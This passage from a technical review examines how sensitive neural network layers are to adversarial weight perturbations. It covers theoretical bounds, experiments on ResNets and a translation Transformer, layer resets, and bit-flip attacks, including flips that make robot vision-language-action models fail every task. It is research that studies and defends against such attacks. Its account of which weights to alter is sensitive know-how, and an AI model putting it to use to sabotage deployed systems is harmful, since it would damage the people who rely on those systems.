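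Relative budgets can also be shared or separate. In the example, A's weights have a total length of 1 and B's have a total length of 10. If each layer may change by a fraction r of its own length, the damages are 1r and 5r, for a total of 6r. All the weights together have a length of about 10.05, and if the attacker may instead change the whole network by a fraction r of that length, the damage is 11.2r. Almost all of this shared budget comes from B's weights, but the attacker can use it on A, and changes A by about nine times as much as A's separate budget would allow. A shared relative budget therefore does not prevent disproportionate changes to a layer with small weights.

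### How changes in different layers interact

The toy network with weights 2 and 3 turns an input of 1 into 6. Adding 0.1 to the first weight raises the output by 0.3, and adding 0.1 to the second raises it by 0.2. Adding 0.1 to both gives 2.1 × 3.1 = 6.51, an increase of 0.51. The extra 0.01 is the product of the two changes (0.1 × 0.1), so it appears only when both layers change.

In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) describe when this happens in networks with piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the logits change in exact proportion to a change in one layer. When several layers change, the change in the logits also includes products of the layer changes. The first-order formula for the logits is therefore exact for a sufficiently small one-layer attack, but only approximate for a whole-network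 attack of the same size. The loss is curved in both cases because it is a non-linear function of the logits.

Products of small changes can add up in a deep network. Suppose 50 layers have one weight each, all equal to 1, and the attacker raises every weight by 2 percent. The first-order formula predicts that the output will double, but it grows by a factor of 1.02⁵⁰, or about 2.69. Raising every weight by 10 percent multiplies the output by about 117, compared with a predicted factor of 6. Interactions can also weaken an attack. Lowering both weights in the two-layer network by 0.1 reduces the output by 0.49, slightly less than the sum of the separate effects, 0.5.

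Interactions matter even more when training has reduced the gradient almost to zero. Suppose the toy network's loss is half the squared difference between its output and 6, so its current weights are at an exact minimum. An L2 change of ε raises the loss by 4.5ε² if made to the first weight alone, and by 2ε² if made to the second alone. Splitting the same budget between the two weights can raise it by about 6.5ε². This is the sum of the two separate increases, whereas the root-sum-of-squares rule would give only about 4.9ε².

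At a minimum of the loss, the benefit of attacking many layers depends on the Hessian entries that link weights in different layers. If those entries are zero, the attacker does best to put the whole shared L2 budget into one layer. If they are as large as possible, the damage from attacking the whole network equals the sum of the damages from attacking each layer alone with the full budget. Attacking 25 equally sensitive layers together could therefore do between 1 and 25 times the damage of attacking one. We can't tell where in that range a network falls from layer sensitivities measured separately.

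### The smallest change to one layer

Evans and Tanner start from the outcome instead of the budget. They choose the logits that the network should produce after the attack and derive the smallest change to one layer that would produce them. For a single input, its Euclidean length is

length of smallest change = ‖s‖ / ‖z‖

Here z is the list of activations entering the layer, and s is the shift needed in the layer's result, before the non-linear function, for the remaining layers to produce the chosen logits. A layer is easy to attack if the needed shift is small or the activations entering it are large.

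The formula holds because a change C to the layer's weights moves its result by Cz, which must equal s. Any part of C that acts only on directions perpendicular to z makes the change larger without moving the result. The smallest C leaves that part out and is szᵀ/‖z‖². If the incoming activations have length 5 and the result must shift by 0.5, the weights must change by at least 0.1.

For the last layer, s is the required change in the logits. Suppose the margin is 0.6. The smallest shift that removes it lowers the correct logit by 0.3 and raises its closest rival by 0.3, and has length 0.42. With incoming activations of length 5, the smallest weight change is about 0.085. For an earlier layer, s also depends on how the later layers respond. If they amplify the relevant shift tenfold, the attacker needs a shift only a tenth as large. But the incoming activations also differ, so the earlier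 layer may still be harder to attack.

When the attacker specifies outputs for many inputs, the activations form a matrix, and the smallest change is the matrix of required shifts multiplied by the activation matrix's pseudoinverse (a generalised inverse that also exists for non-square matrices). This change can be very large if inputs with similar activations need different shifts. Suppose two images produce the activations (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and the attacker wants to raise one neuron's result by 1 for the first image only. The required weight change is (1, −10), which has length of about 10. If the second image did not matter, the change would be (1, 0), which has length 1. If the two images had identical activations, no change to that layer could give them different results.

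The formula requires the part of the network after the attacked layer to be locally invertible, meaning that one can work back from the chosen logits to a nearby output of that layer. ReLU violates this condition for negative inputs because it turns them all into zero. Evans and Tanner show that the formula still holds if the later weights are invertible and every input to the later ReLUs is positive both before and after the attack. This is demanding, because many neurons in an ordinary ReLU classifier output zero for any given image.

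Most hidden layers have more neurons than the network has classes, so many different shifts can produce the same logits. The smallest attack uses the shortest of these shifts, and an arbitrary choice gives only an upper limit on its size. The formula is exact for specified logits and a known shift that produces them, but an attacker who accepts any logits that give a wrong label may need a smaller change.

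Evans and Tanner extend the result to several parts of real image classifiers. They rewrite a convolution as a matrix multiplication and absorb skip connections (which carry activations past a block of layers) and batch normalisation into the parts of the network before or after the attacked layer. Pooling, which replaces a group of activations with their average or maximum, has no exact inverse, so when it comes after the attacked layer they choose one of the possible inputs that would produce the required output. This gives an upper limit on the smallest change needed. For language models such as Phi-2, they replace the later layers with a linear approximation and describe the result as a tool for analysing sensitivity, not a formal guarantee.

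### Tests on a five-layer network

To test the formula, Evans and Tanner trained a five-layer network to sort points in a plane into four classes. It used LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero and is therefore invertible. For one point, they calculated the smallest change to each layer that would make the margin just negative. They then trained one layer at a time to favor the wrong class, trying three strengths of penalty on the size of the change.

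| Layer | Calculated minimum | Smallest change found that altered the class | Largest change found that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654 | 0.126 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264 | 0.130 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.110 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.112 | 0.091 |

No successful change was smaller than the calculated minimum. For layers 4 and 5, the successful changes were within 7 percent of it, which strongly supports the formula. The evidence for the first three layers is weaker because the search jumped from changes that were too small to changes that were much larger than necessary. In layer 2, for example, a change of 0.126 failed and the next, 0.654, moved the margin to −15.17, so these results don't show whether the calculated minimum of 0.198 is the actual threshold.

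Layer 4 is about four times as sensitive as layer 1, judging by the calculated minimum changes. But the weakest penalty produced successful changes of 0.566, 0.654, 0.264, 0.195 and 0.406 in layers 1 to 5. Ranking the layers by these figures would make layer 2 the hardest to attack and layer 5 harder to attack than layer 3. A search for any successful attack, rather than the smallest, can therefore give a misleading ranking. The calculated ranking is also limited, because it uses absolute changes and so depends on how the layers are scaled.

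If the first-order rule held for these five layers, a change spread over all of them would need a length of about 0.062, compared with 0.104 for layer 4 alone. It would be shorter by a factor of about 1.7, somewhat below the maximum of √5, or about 2.2, which would require five equally sensitive layers. The rule is approximate here because Evans and Tanner specify several logits rather than a single quantity such as the loss.

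### From one layer to several

There is no closed formula for the smallest total change to several layers that produces a given output. Evans and Tanner prove that letting the attacker change more layers never increases this minimum, because the attacker can leave the additional layers alone. The result applies to any network, including large language models, but doesn't show how much the attacker gains.

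They also derive a lower limit on the change needed to alter a classification. The Lipschitz constant K is the most that the logits can move for each unit of change in the weights. For L2, any change that alters the class must have a length of at least

margin / (√2 K)

The factor √2 appears because the most efficient change moves two logits in opposite directions. For the last layer and a single input, K equals the length of the incoming activations, so a margin of 0.6 and a length of 5 again give the exact minimum of 0.085. For earlier layers, the limit is usually looser because it assumes that the most damaging direction for the weights is also the most damaging for the margin.

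The limit covers changes in any number of layers, but K is hard to find. If several layers may change without restriction, no finite K works for all weights, because the effect of changing one layer grows with the size of the weights in the others. Evans and Tanner estimate K from how fast the logits respond to small changes near the current weights. Their method repeatedly adjusts a direction in weight space to find the one that moves the logits most, which took about ten rounds in their experiments. This local value for the whole network must lie between the largest one-layer value and the square root of the sum of the squared one-layer values, so the first-order comparison applies here too. A local estimate can't guarantee safety for large changes, which also weakens their use of the limit to predict how much pruning a network can withstand.

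Evans and Tanner next compared one-layer and multi-layer attacks on a ten-layer linear network, which has no non-linear functions between its layers. They trained it on 1,000 points from the same four-class problem, changed the label of one training point, and retrained the network while penalising the squared length of the weight changes. They unfroze a single layer in one set of runs and layers 1 to k together, for increasing values of k, in the other.

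The total change shrank when more layers were unfrozen, as the theorem predicts for the true minimum. Some of this decline would have occurred even if the attacker had changed only one layer, because the first layer required the largest change when attacked alone. Once the second layer was also unfrozen, the attacker could alter that one instead, with a much smaller change. The test confirms that access to more layers helps, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of changing several together.

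The size of the parameter change needed to attack a single layer fell sharply from layer 1 to layer 2, rose gradually through most of the network, and fell again at the last layer. Evans and Tanner attribute the two drops to the different dimensions of the first and last layers. In the layers between, they find that the required output change depended increasingly on directions in which the activations, or the response of the later layers, were weak. The estimated lower limit on the size of the parameter change followed a similar slope, and none of the changes fell below it.

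The five-layer network had shown almost the opposite trend, with each layer up to the fourth needing a smaller change than the one before. The two experiments differ in depth, in non-linearity, and in whether the attack had to preserve the classification of the other training points, so we can't tell which of these caused the difference. But together they show that sensitivity neither always rises nor always falls with depth, even in very small networks. Evans and Tanner repeated the ten-layer experiment with ReLU and tanh (a smooth S-shaped function), but all three versions had only two input coordinates and four classes, so the size of the gain in these networks is a poor guide to its size in a modern image classifier.

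### Tracing an error through the layers

For an L∞ budget, Tsai and colleagues instead follow the largest possible error from the changed layer to the output. Unlike Evans and Tanner's exact formula, their bound doesn't require the later layers to be invertible.

Suppose every weight in layer k may change by ε. Each neuron's result can then change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute incoming activations. ReLU can't increase the error. In the next layer, the error grows by at most the largest row sum, meaning the largest total of absolute weights that feed any one neuron. This repeats until the last layer, where the error affects the gap between two logits through the difference between their rows of weights. For a layer before the last, the result is

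change in gap ≤ ε ‖z^(k−1)‖₁ × R^(k+1) × … × R^(L−1) × ‖W_i^L − W_j^L‖₁

where z^(k−1) is the list of incoming activations, R^m is the largest row sum in layer m, and W_i^L and W_j^L are the rows of weights for the two logits. In a three-layer network, suppose the absolute inputs add up to 10, the second layer's largest row sum is 4, and the difference between the two final rows has an absolute sum of 3. Changing every weight in the first layer by up to 0.001 can then change the gap by at most 0.001 × 10 × 4 × 3 = 0.12. A margin of 0.6 over that rival is safe for any budget below 0.005.

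The preprint version of the paper, *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021), has a separate lemma for the last layer. The limit for that layer is 2ε times the sum of the incoming activations, because the attacker can lower every weight for one class and raise every weight for another. This attack reaches the limit when the activations are non-negative, as in a ReLU network.

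For earlier layers, the bound is usually much too high because it assumes that the error has the worst possible signs for every neuron in every later layer at once. An attacker can choose signs that suit one neuron, but its neighbours have different weights, so much of the error will cancel out in them. The true worst case reaches the bound only in special networks, such as those with positive weights, equal row sums, and a final row for one class that exceeds the other in every entry. Evans and Tanner criticise the bound as pessimistic for this reason. It also becomes more pessimistic as the number of later layers grows, so ranking layers by it may make early layers look more fragile than they are.

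When every layer may change, Tsai and colleagues add up the errors that start in each layer. To account for interactions between layers, they also replace the original activations with the largest ones that the attacked earlier layers could produce. In the toy network with weights 2 and 3 and a budget of 0.1 per weight, the first layer contributes 0.1 × 1 × 3 = 0.3. The second contributes 0.1 × 2.1 = 0.21, where 2.1 is the activation after the first weight has changed. The total of 0.51 is exactly the increase found earlier.

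The whole-network bound is therefore at least the sum of the one-layer bounds, as the L∞ row of the first-order comparison suggests. In wide networks, the larger activations can make it far higher than that sum. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and every weight rises by 0.001, the sum of its activations may increase by as much as the sum of the previous layer's activations. The same can happen in each later layer. In a deep network, a bound that grows this fast can certify safety only for very small budgets. Its failure to certify a network is weak evidence that a real attack would succeed, and the ratio of the whole-network bound to a one-layer bound does not measure the attacker's actual gain.

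### When depth helps the attacker

Tsai and colleagues limit how much damage several layers can do together. Yu and colleagues prove a result in the other direction, a minimum that an attacker can always achieve by combining them. They consider the product of the network's weight matrices and allow a separate set of changes in each layer. The only important condition on these sets is that whenever a change is allowed, its exact opposite is allowed too. The largest achievable product then satisfies

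largest squared length ≥ original squared length + T₁² + T₂² + … + T_m²

T_k is the largest length the product can have when the attacker replaces layer k's matrix with an allowed change to that matrix and leaves the other matrices unchanged. Each T_k measures how much one layer can contribute, and by the lemma, the square of the layers' combined contribution is at least the sum of the squares of the T_k.

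The proof takes the best change for each layer separately and considers every combination of plus and minus signs. Averaging over these combinations removes the terms that could cancel each other and leaves a sum of squares. At least one combination must do as well as the average. In the toy network, the four combinations of ±0.1 changes give squared outputs of 42.38, 37.09, 34.69 and 30.36. Their average, 36.13, is the original squared output of 36 plus the two layers' contributions of 0.3² = 0.09 and 0.2² = 0.04. The lemma therefore guarantees an output of at least √36.13 ≈ 6.011, although the best attack gives 6.51.

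The guarantee is so weak here because both changes can push the single output in the same direction, so their lengths add. The lemma also has to hold for networks with many outputs, where the contributions of different layers may be perpendicular and the squares of their lengths add instead.

Yu and colleagues apply the lemma to attacks that keep a prediction correct but make it easier to overturn by changing the input. They choose weight changes perpendicular to the activations for a given image, so every activation and logit for that image stays the same. These weight changes alter the slope, which is the rate at which the gap between two logits responds to small changes in the image. In a ReLU network, this slope is a product of weight matrices with the inactive neurons removed, so the lemma applies. If the slope is steeper and the gap is the same, a smaller change to the image should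 be enough to overturn the prediction.

Their measure of robustness is the squared ratio of the gap to the length of its slope, taken for the most vulnerable rival class. It approximates the squared distance to the nearest misclassified image. For a network with L hidden layers and a budget of ε per weight, they prove that some attack achieves

robustness after ≤ robustness before × 4G² / (4G² + ε²S)

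S = (L − 1)(sbc)² + c² + (2sb)²

G is an upper limit on the slope of any logit. The constants b and c are lower limits on how strongly each neuron responds to the image and how strongly it affects the gap between logits, and s reflects the angle between certain slopes and the activations. Each of the L − 1 layers after the first adds a term (sbc)². If the constants stay the same as the network becomes deeper, S grows without limit and the guaranteed robustness after the attack approaches zero.

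The theorem may require a very deep network to guarantee a substantial effect. If G, b, c and s are all 1 and ε is 0.01, it needs about 40,000 layers to guarantee that the squared distance will halve, which shortens the distance itself by 29 percent. Larger values of b and c would reduce the required depth considerably. The proof counts changes to only one neuron in each hidden layer, so a real attack, which can change every neuron, may need far fewer layers.

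The conditions are a bigger obstacle to applying the theorem to real networks. Taken literally, a positive b requires every hidden neuron to respond to the image, but an inactive ReLU neuron has a slope of zero and so breaks this condition. The constants could also shrink as layers are added, which would cancel the advantage of depth. Yu and colleagues prove a second version for a distribution of images that allows some neurons to be inactive. It requires the activations in each layer to lie in a low-dimensional subspace, so that the attacker can find changes that affect none of the ordinary images. Real activations may come close to this, but the theorem guarantees unchanged accuracy only if they lie in such a subspace exactly.

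In Yu and colleagues' experiments on VGG19, an image classifier, much deeper versions were easier to attack, which agrees with the predicted direction. But in both the experiments and the theorem, the budget applies to each weight separately, so every added layer allows the attacker a larger total change. Neither result shows that a deeper network would be easier to attack if the total L2 change stayed fixed.

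## Which layers are most sensitive in image classifiers and small text networks?

In most image classifiers that researchers have attacked layer by layer, the early layers and the normalisation parameters were fragile and the last layers were fairly robust. In a small translation network, however, the last layers were among the fragile ones. The experiments changed the parameters in very different ways, from altering a few weights by a large amount to resetting a whole layer, and some of the rankings depend heavily on the type of change.

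### Probing a classifier and a translation network

Sun and colleagues used their measure of worst-case damage to compare the parts of two trained networks. One was ResNet-34, an image classifier whose convolutional layers form four successive stages. The other was a German-to-English translation Transformer, with six encoder layers that process the German sentence and six decoder layers that produce the English one.

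To compare types of component, the attack could change only the 10 weights with the largest gradients in each, by up to 10 per weight in ResNet-34 and up to 0.2 in the Transformer. To compare positions, it could change 100 weights in each stage or layer.

Normalisation layers were the most fragile in both networks. Sun and colleagues suggest that these layers adjust the distribution of the activations, so a slight error can disrupt all the computation that follows. Convolutions were more sensitive than fully connected layers, perhaps because a convolution applies the same filter at every position in the image, which repeats any error in the filter. Attention layers and word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) were fairly robust. Sensitivity also varied with depth. The lower stages of ResNet-34 and the upper layers of the Transformer's decoder were the most fragile, while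 the encoder had no clear trend.

The appendix gives ResNet-34's accuracy after attacks on 100 weights with an L2 budget. It supports only part of the claim about lower stages.

| Dataset and L2 budget | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 94.3 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 62.2 | 29.6 | 31.9 | about 94.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 13.5 | 13.2 | 11.8 | 92.5 |
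| ImageNet, no attack | 72.5 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 69.9 | 71.3 |
| ImageNet, 2 | 51.6 | 56.9 | 63.0 | 64.2 |
| ImageNet, 5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 27.2 |

Stage 4 is the most robust under every attack in the table, but the order of the other three varies, so sensitivity does not decline steadily from the first stage to the last. Stage 1 is the most fragile on ImageNet at a budget of 2, but clearly the most robust of the three on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 50. Two figure captions in the appendix describe the lower layers as more robust, which contradicts the main text.

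In the Transformer, an attack with a budget of 1 on the decoder's last layer lowered the BLEU score from 35.33 to 21.90, while the same attack on any other decoder layer left it above 34. The finding about "upper layers" is therefore mostly about one layer. In the encoder, the same budget lowered the score to 1.76 in the last layer and 9.68 in the third, but left it above 33 in the other four. Sensitivity varies more between layers in the encoder than in the decoder, but shows no trend with depth. The encoder's last layer is more fragile than the decoder's, possibly because every decoder layer uses the encoder's final output.

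### How much of the ranking comes from the design?

Ten weights are a much larger share of some network components than of others. ResNet-34 has about 21.3 million convolution weights, 513,000 parameters in its only fully connected layer, and 17,000 in its normalisation layers. Ten weights therefore make up about one in 1,700 of the normalisation parameters, but about one in two million of the convolution weights.

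A single scale parameter in a normalisation layer also has more effect than a single convolutional weight, because it multiplies a whole channel (one of the feature maps that a convolution produces). Changing it has the same effect as rescaling every weight in the filter that produces that channel, and most filters in the last stage have 4,608 weights. Normalisation layers are therefore a good target for an attacker who can alter only a few stored numbers, but they might not be the most fragile if the attacker could change the same fraction of every layer.

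The comparison between stages has a similar problem, because stage 4 has 59 times as many weights as stage 1. This makes 100 weights a much smaller share of stage 4, which could explain some of its robustness, although the attack also has more weights to choose from there.

The budget of 10 is a more serious problem. Under a common initialisation method, most convolution weights in ResNet-34 start with a typical size of 0.02 to 0.06, so a change of 10 is hundreds of times larger than an ordinary weight. The gradient predicts the effect of such a large change poorly. When Sun and colleagues changed 100 random weights in the ImageNet network by 10 each, accuracy fell to 0.2 percent, almost as low as the 0.1 percent they got by using the gradient to choose weights. With a budget of 1, random changes had no visible effect, while chosen ones still cut accuracy to 0.1 percent.

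Moving 100 weights by 10 each is a change of Euclidean length 100, which is 20 times the largest ImageNet budget in the table above. Three of the four stages had already collapsed at that ImageNet budget. The Transformer's budget of 0.2 is much more reasonable.

These objections least affect the result for normalisation layers, at least for attacks on a fixed number of weights. Sun and colleagues also mapped ResNet-34 in more detail, with budgets of 0.5 on ImageNet and 5 on CIFAR-10, and found that batch normalisation was usually more fragile than neighbouring components. The finding that the decoder's last layer is fragile also holds up, since it was the most damaged decoder layer at every budget from 0.2 to 5.

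The comparison between convolutions and fully connected layers is weaker. ResNet-34's only fully connected layer is also its last layer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of layer type from that of position, and the Transformer has no convolutions. The robustness of embeddings is also partly due to the experiment's design because, as Sun and colleagues point out, a few changed weights can affect only a few words.

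*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* provides independent evidence on normalisation from six image classifiers that store most weights as 8-bit integers but keep their biases, which absorb the batch-normalisation step, at higher precision. A random bit flip in the median group of biases changed the logits 65 to 12,000 times as much as one in the median group of weights, measured by the average squared change. In ResNet18, a flip in the high-precision parameters lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with zero for a flip in the 8-bit weights.

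The number format accounts for some of this gap. Flipping the top bit moves a 32-bit integer by about two billion steps and an 8-bit integer by 128. The 32-bit steps are finer, but not nearly enough to cancel the difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show how fragile the biases would be if every parameter could move equally far.

A relative budget avoids the problem of fixed counts. *TEE-X* (2026), a method for running vision transformers partly inside a processor's protected area, changes one layer at a time by an amount proportional to the Euclidean length of that layer's weights. It uses the resulting drop in accuracy as the layer's sensitivity score.

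### Flipping signs in the early layers

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) provides striking evidence that early layers are fragile. Its attack flips the sign bits of the largest weights and needs neither data nor gradients. Each flip changes a weight by twice its magnitude, so the attack makes a large relative change to very few weights.

Across 48 ImageNet classifiers, flipping the signs of random weights usually did little damage, and many networks tolerated up to 100,000 flips. But two well-chosen flips removed 99.8 percent of ResNet-50's accuracy. In convolutional networks, Galil and colleagues allow only one flip per filter, because a second can partly cancel the first. Many early filters detect edges by giving positive weights to one side and negative weights to the other. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so flipping a weight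 on each side often causes errors with opposite signs.

In many of the networks, flips in early layers did far more damage than flips elsewhere. In ShuffleNetV2, a compact classifier, flipping the largest weight in the first two layers removed 93.9 percent of the accuracy. Flipping the largest weight in the first layer alone removed 59.5 percent, so the more damaging weight must be in the second layer. Five flips in the last ten layers removed only 0.17 percent. Galil and colleagues attribute this pattern to errors in basic feature detectors, which spread and compound through the later layers.

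The attack targets the largest weights, which are not always the most damaging ones to flip. When it could choose the largest weight anywhere in ShuffleNetV2, one flip removed only 0.13 percent of the accuracy, even though the devastating weight in the second layer was still available. In the first layer, two flips did less damage than one (53.7 percent against 59.5). The results show that ShuffleNetV2 has a few critical weights near its input, but later layers may also have critical weights that the attack missed because they are not especially large.

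Early layers are not always the most fragile. In Evans and Tanner's five-layer network, which had no convolutions, the first layer was the hardest to attack.

The most sensitive layer also differs between robot controllers. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) searched for the most damaging bit flips in models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. In OpenVLA, these were in an early layer of the language model, and three flips were enough to make the robot fail every task. In π0, they were in the final layer of the part that generates the actions.

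### Resetting one layer at a time

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, measured how much a network's accuracy depends on what each layer learned. After training the network, they reset one layer to its initial random weights and left the others unchanged. In a second test, they gave the layer new random weights from the same distribution. They did not retrain after either change. They called a layer "critical" if the change greatly increased the test error and "ambient" if it made almost no difference.

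In a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on handwritten digits, only the first layer was critical, meaning that resetting it to its initial values greatly reduced accuracy. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers were critical and the later ones were ambient, meaning that resetting them had little effect. In ResNets, the critical layers were spread through the network, and each stage behaved somewhat like a small VGG network, with its sensitive layers near the start.

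In each ResNet stage, the blocks after the first could often be reset with very little increase in error, especially in deeper networks. The table gives the average error after resetting one of these blocks.

| Network and dataset | Error before reset | Average error after reset |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40% | 9.77% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54% | 8.74% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74% | 38.54% |
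| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74% | 32.42% |

In fully connected networks, layers after the first were more robust when the network was wider and less robust when the task was harder. In ResNet-18, many blocks that were robust on CIFAR-10 became sensitive on ImageNet. Zhang, Bengio and Singer conclude that a large network trained on an easy task relies on only a few of its layers. They left batch normalisation out of their main ResNet experiments, but the differences between layers remained clear when they added it.

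In the digit network, giving any layer new random weights reduced accuracy to chance, which was more harmful than resetting the layer to its original random weights. This is probably because the other layers had adapted during training to how the original weights mix their inputs. Residual blocks that tolerated a reset also tolerated new random weights, probably because skip connections carry most of the signal past them.

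### Why a harmless reset does not make a layer robust

The distance a layer's weights moved during training does not reliably predict whether the layer is ambient. In the digit network, neither the L2 nor the L∞ distance clearly matched the damage from a reset. In VGG16, resetting the later layers was harmless even though some of their weights had moved a long way. Those layers' weights had moved little on average, so the L2 distance did match the damage in that network.

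A layer's weights can move far during training without much effect, because the effect also depends on the direction of the movement. Suppose the weights move a distance of 10 and the layer's incoming activations have length 5. Undoing the movement could shift the layer's output by as much as 50. But if only a hundredth of the movement acts along those activations, the shift is 0.5, and later layers may dampen it further.

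Resetting a layer to its initial weights tests only one change, whose direction and size depend on how training went, so it is not a worst-case attack. If the reset moves the weights by an L2 distance of 10 and ruins the network, an attacker with an L2 budget of 10 can do at least as much damage. But if the reset is harmless, another change of length 10, or a much smaller one along the gradient, might still be disastrous. A critical layer, whose reset ruins the network, is therefore certainly vulnerable to large changes, whereas an ambient layer, whose reset is harmless, may or may not be. Resets also give each layer a different budget, because each layer moves a different distance in training.

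Layers that are ambient on their own can be critical together. In a digit network with five hidden layers, resetting any one layer after the first did little harm, but resetting all of those layers at once did a lot. Zhang, Bengio and Singer could reset about half the layers together with little harm if they chose every other one.

They also trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet with all the later blocks of each stage frozen at their initial values, and its error rose from 31.74 to 35.75 percent. Without those blocks, it rose to 41.50 percent. Resetting a single one of these blocks had raised the error by less than a percentage point on average.

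### From critical layers to degrees of criticality

Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, repeated the experiment on ResNet-18 but reset each convolution separately instead of whole blocks. One convolution, the second in the first block of stage 2, was clearly critical, while resetting most of the others had little effect. The pattern was similar with a different initialisation method and a different optimiser. Neither the distance a layer had moved nor the singular values of its weights distinguished critical layers from the rest.

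They then replaced the two categories with a continuous measure. It combines how far a layer can move back towards its initial weights with how much random noise it can tolerate there:

criticality = smallest value of (α × d / σ)², subject to average training error ≤ a chosen limit

Here d is the distance between the layer's initial and trained weights, α is the fraction of that distance remaining (0 for a full reset and 1 for no reset), and σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each weight. Suppose two layers have both moved a distance of 10. The first stays within the error limit at α = 0.2 with noise of 0.1, which gives a criticality of 400. The second needs α = 0.9 and tolerates noise of only 0.05, which gives 32,400.

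Summed over all layers, this measure was better than the alternatives at predicting which of nine architectures would generalise best. Its rank correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.55 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, compared with 0.42 and 0.33 for the best alternative on each. This test compares whole networks, so it doesn't confirm the ranking of layers within a network. The measure also averages over random noise, which usually misses the most harmful directions.

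### Are the largest weights the most sensitive?

Layers can differ in sensitivity partly because their weights differ in size. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of size, using "neuron" to mean a single weight. They ranked all the weights in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 by absolute size, regardless of layer, and split each network's ranking into ten equal groups. They disturbed one group at a time, either by adding or subtracting a fixed amount or by multiplying or dividing by a fixed factor.

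The next table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each number is a percentage of the total damage in eleven tests, one for each group and one for a random tenth of the weights. (The paper labels the numbers as percentage points of lost accuracy, but they add up to 100 in 15 of its 16 rows, so they are almost certainly shares.)

| Disturbance | Largest tenth | Second tenth | Third tenth | Smallest tenth | Random tenth |
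|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 45.2 | 14.7 | 10.3 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Subtract | 38.4 | 17.0 | 11.1 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| Multiply | 74.4 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Divide | 79.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

Proportional changes do almost all their damage in the largest tenth of the weights, while fixed changes spread the damage over the first few groups. Part of this difference comes from the test, because halving a weight of 0.2 moves it 50 times as far as halving a weight of 0.004. Chen and colleagues therefore consider the fixed changes a fairer comparison.

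Changing weights by a fixed amount can even do more damage when the weights are small than when they are large. When Chen and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from weights in ResNet-18 trained on Mini-ImageNet, three groups of fairly small weights each accounted for 21.4 percent of the damage, compared with 15.7 percent for the largest tenth. The result did not recur when they added the amount instead, or in ResNet-50, so it may be specific to that network.

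A weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. Chen and colleagues also set weights to zero one at a time and identified the tenth whose removal reduced accuracy the most. On CIFAR-10, only slightly more than a quarter of these were among the largest tenth of weights, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance. They warn that ranking weights by the effect of their removal is noisy in large networks, where removing a single weight hardly changes accuracy.

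A final test permanently removed a group of weights and retrained the rest. Without the largest tenth of their weights, both ResNets stayed at about 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, the level of guessing. Further tests traced the damage to a narrow band of weights around the largest 0.1 percent.

Batch normalisation may explain this. Its scale parameters start at 1, far above typical convolution weights, and ResNet-18 has 4,800 of them, or about 0.04 percent of its parameters. If the ranking included them, removing this band would have fixed whole channels at constant values, and retraining the other weights could not have restored the signal. LeNet, which has no batch normalisation, still did better than guessing after the same treatment, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

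The ten groups span multiple layers, so the study does not rank layers. However, common initialisation methods give larger weights to layers with fewer channels, which in a ResNet are the early ones. A proportional attack on the whole network may therefore change early layers more than late ones, which could contribute to the early layers' apparent fragility.

The table below sets the results side by side.

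| Study | Change allowed | Damage measured | Most sensitive parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, component types | 10 weights per component, by up to 10 (ResNet-34) or 0.2 (Transformer) | Accuracy or BLEU score | Normalisation layers |
| Sun and colleagues, ResNet-34 stages | 100 weights per stage, L2 budget | Accuracy | First three stages, in varying order |
| Sun and colleagues, Transformer layers | One layer at a time, budgets of 0.2 to 5 | BLEU score | Last decoder layer; third and last encoder layers |
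| *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* | One random bit flip | Change in logits, accuracy | Biases that absorb batch normalisation |
| Galil and colleagues | A few sign flips in the largest weights | Share of accuracy lost | Early layers in many classifiers |
| Evans and Tanner, five-layer network | Smallest L2 change to one layer | Label of one point | Fourth and fifth layers |
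| *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* | A few chosen bit flips | Robot's actions and task success | Early language-model layer (OpenVLA); last action layer (π0) |
| Zhang, Bengio and Singer | Reset of one layer or block | Test error | First layer (digit network); early layers (VGG); several across the network (ResNets) |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Reset of one convolution | Training error | One convolution in stage 2 of ResNet-18 |
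| Chen and colleagues | Fixed or proportional change to a tenth of all weights | Accuracy | Usually the largest weights, whatever their layer |

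## Which layers are most sensitive in large language models?

In most of the large language models that researchers have attacked, the weights that do the most damage when changed one at a time are in the first few layers, usually in a matrix called the down-projection. In one model, they were nearer the middle. Almost all of this evidence comes from attacks on a handful of weights. An estimate for small changes spread over a whole layer gives the opposite ranking, with the last layers the most sensitive.

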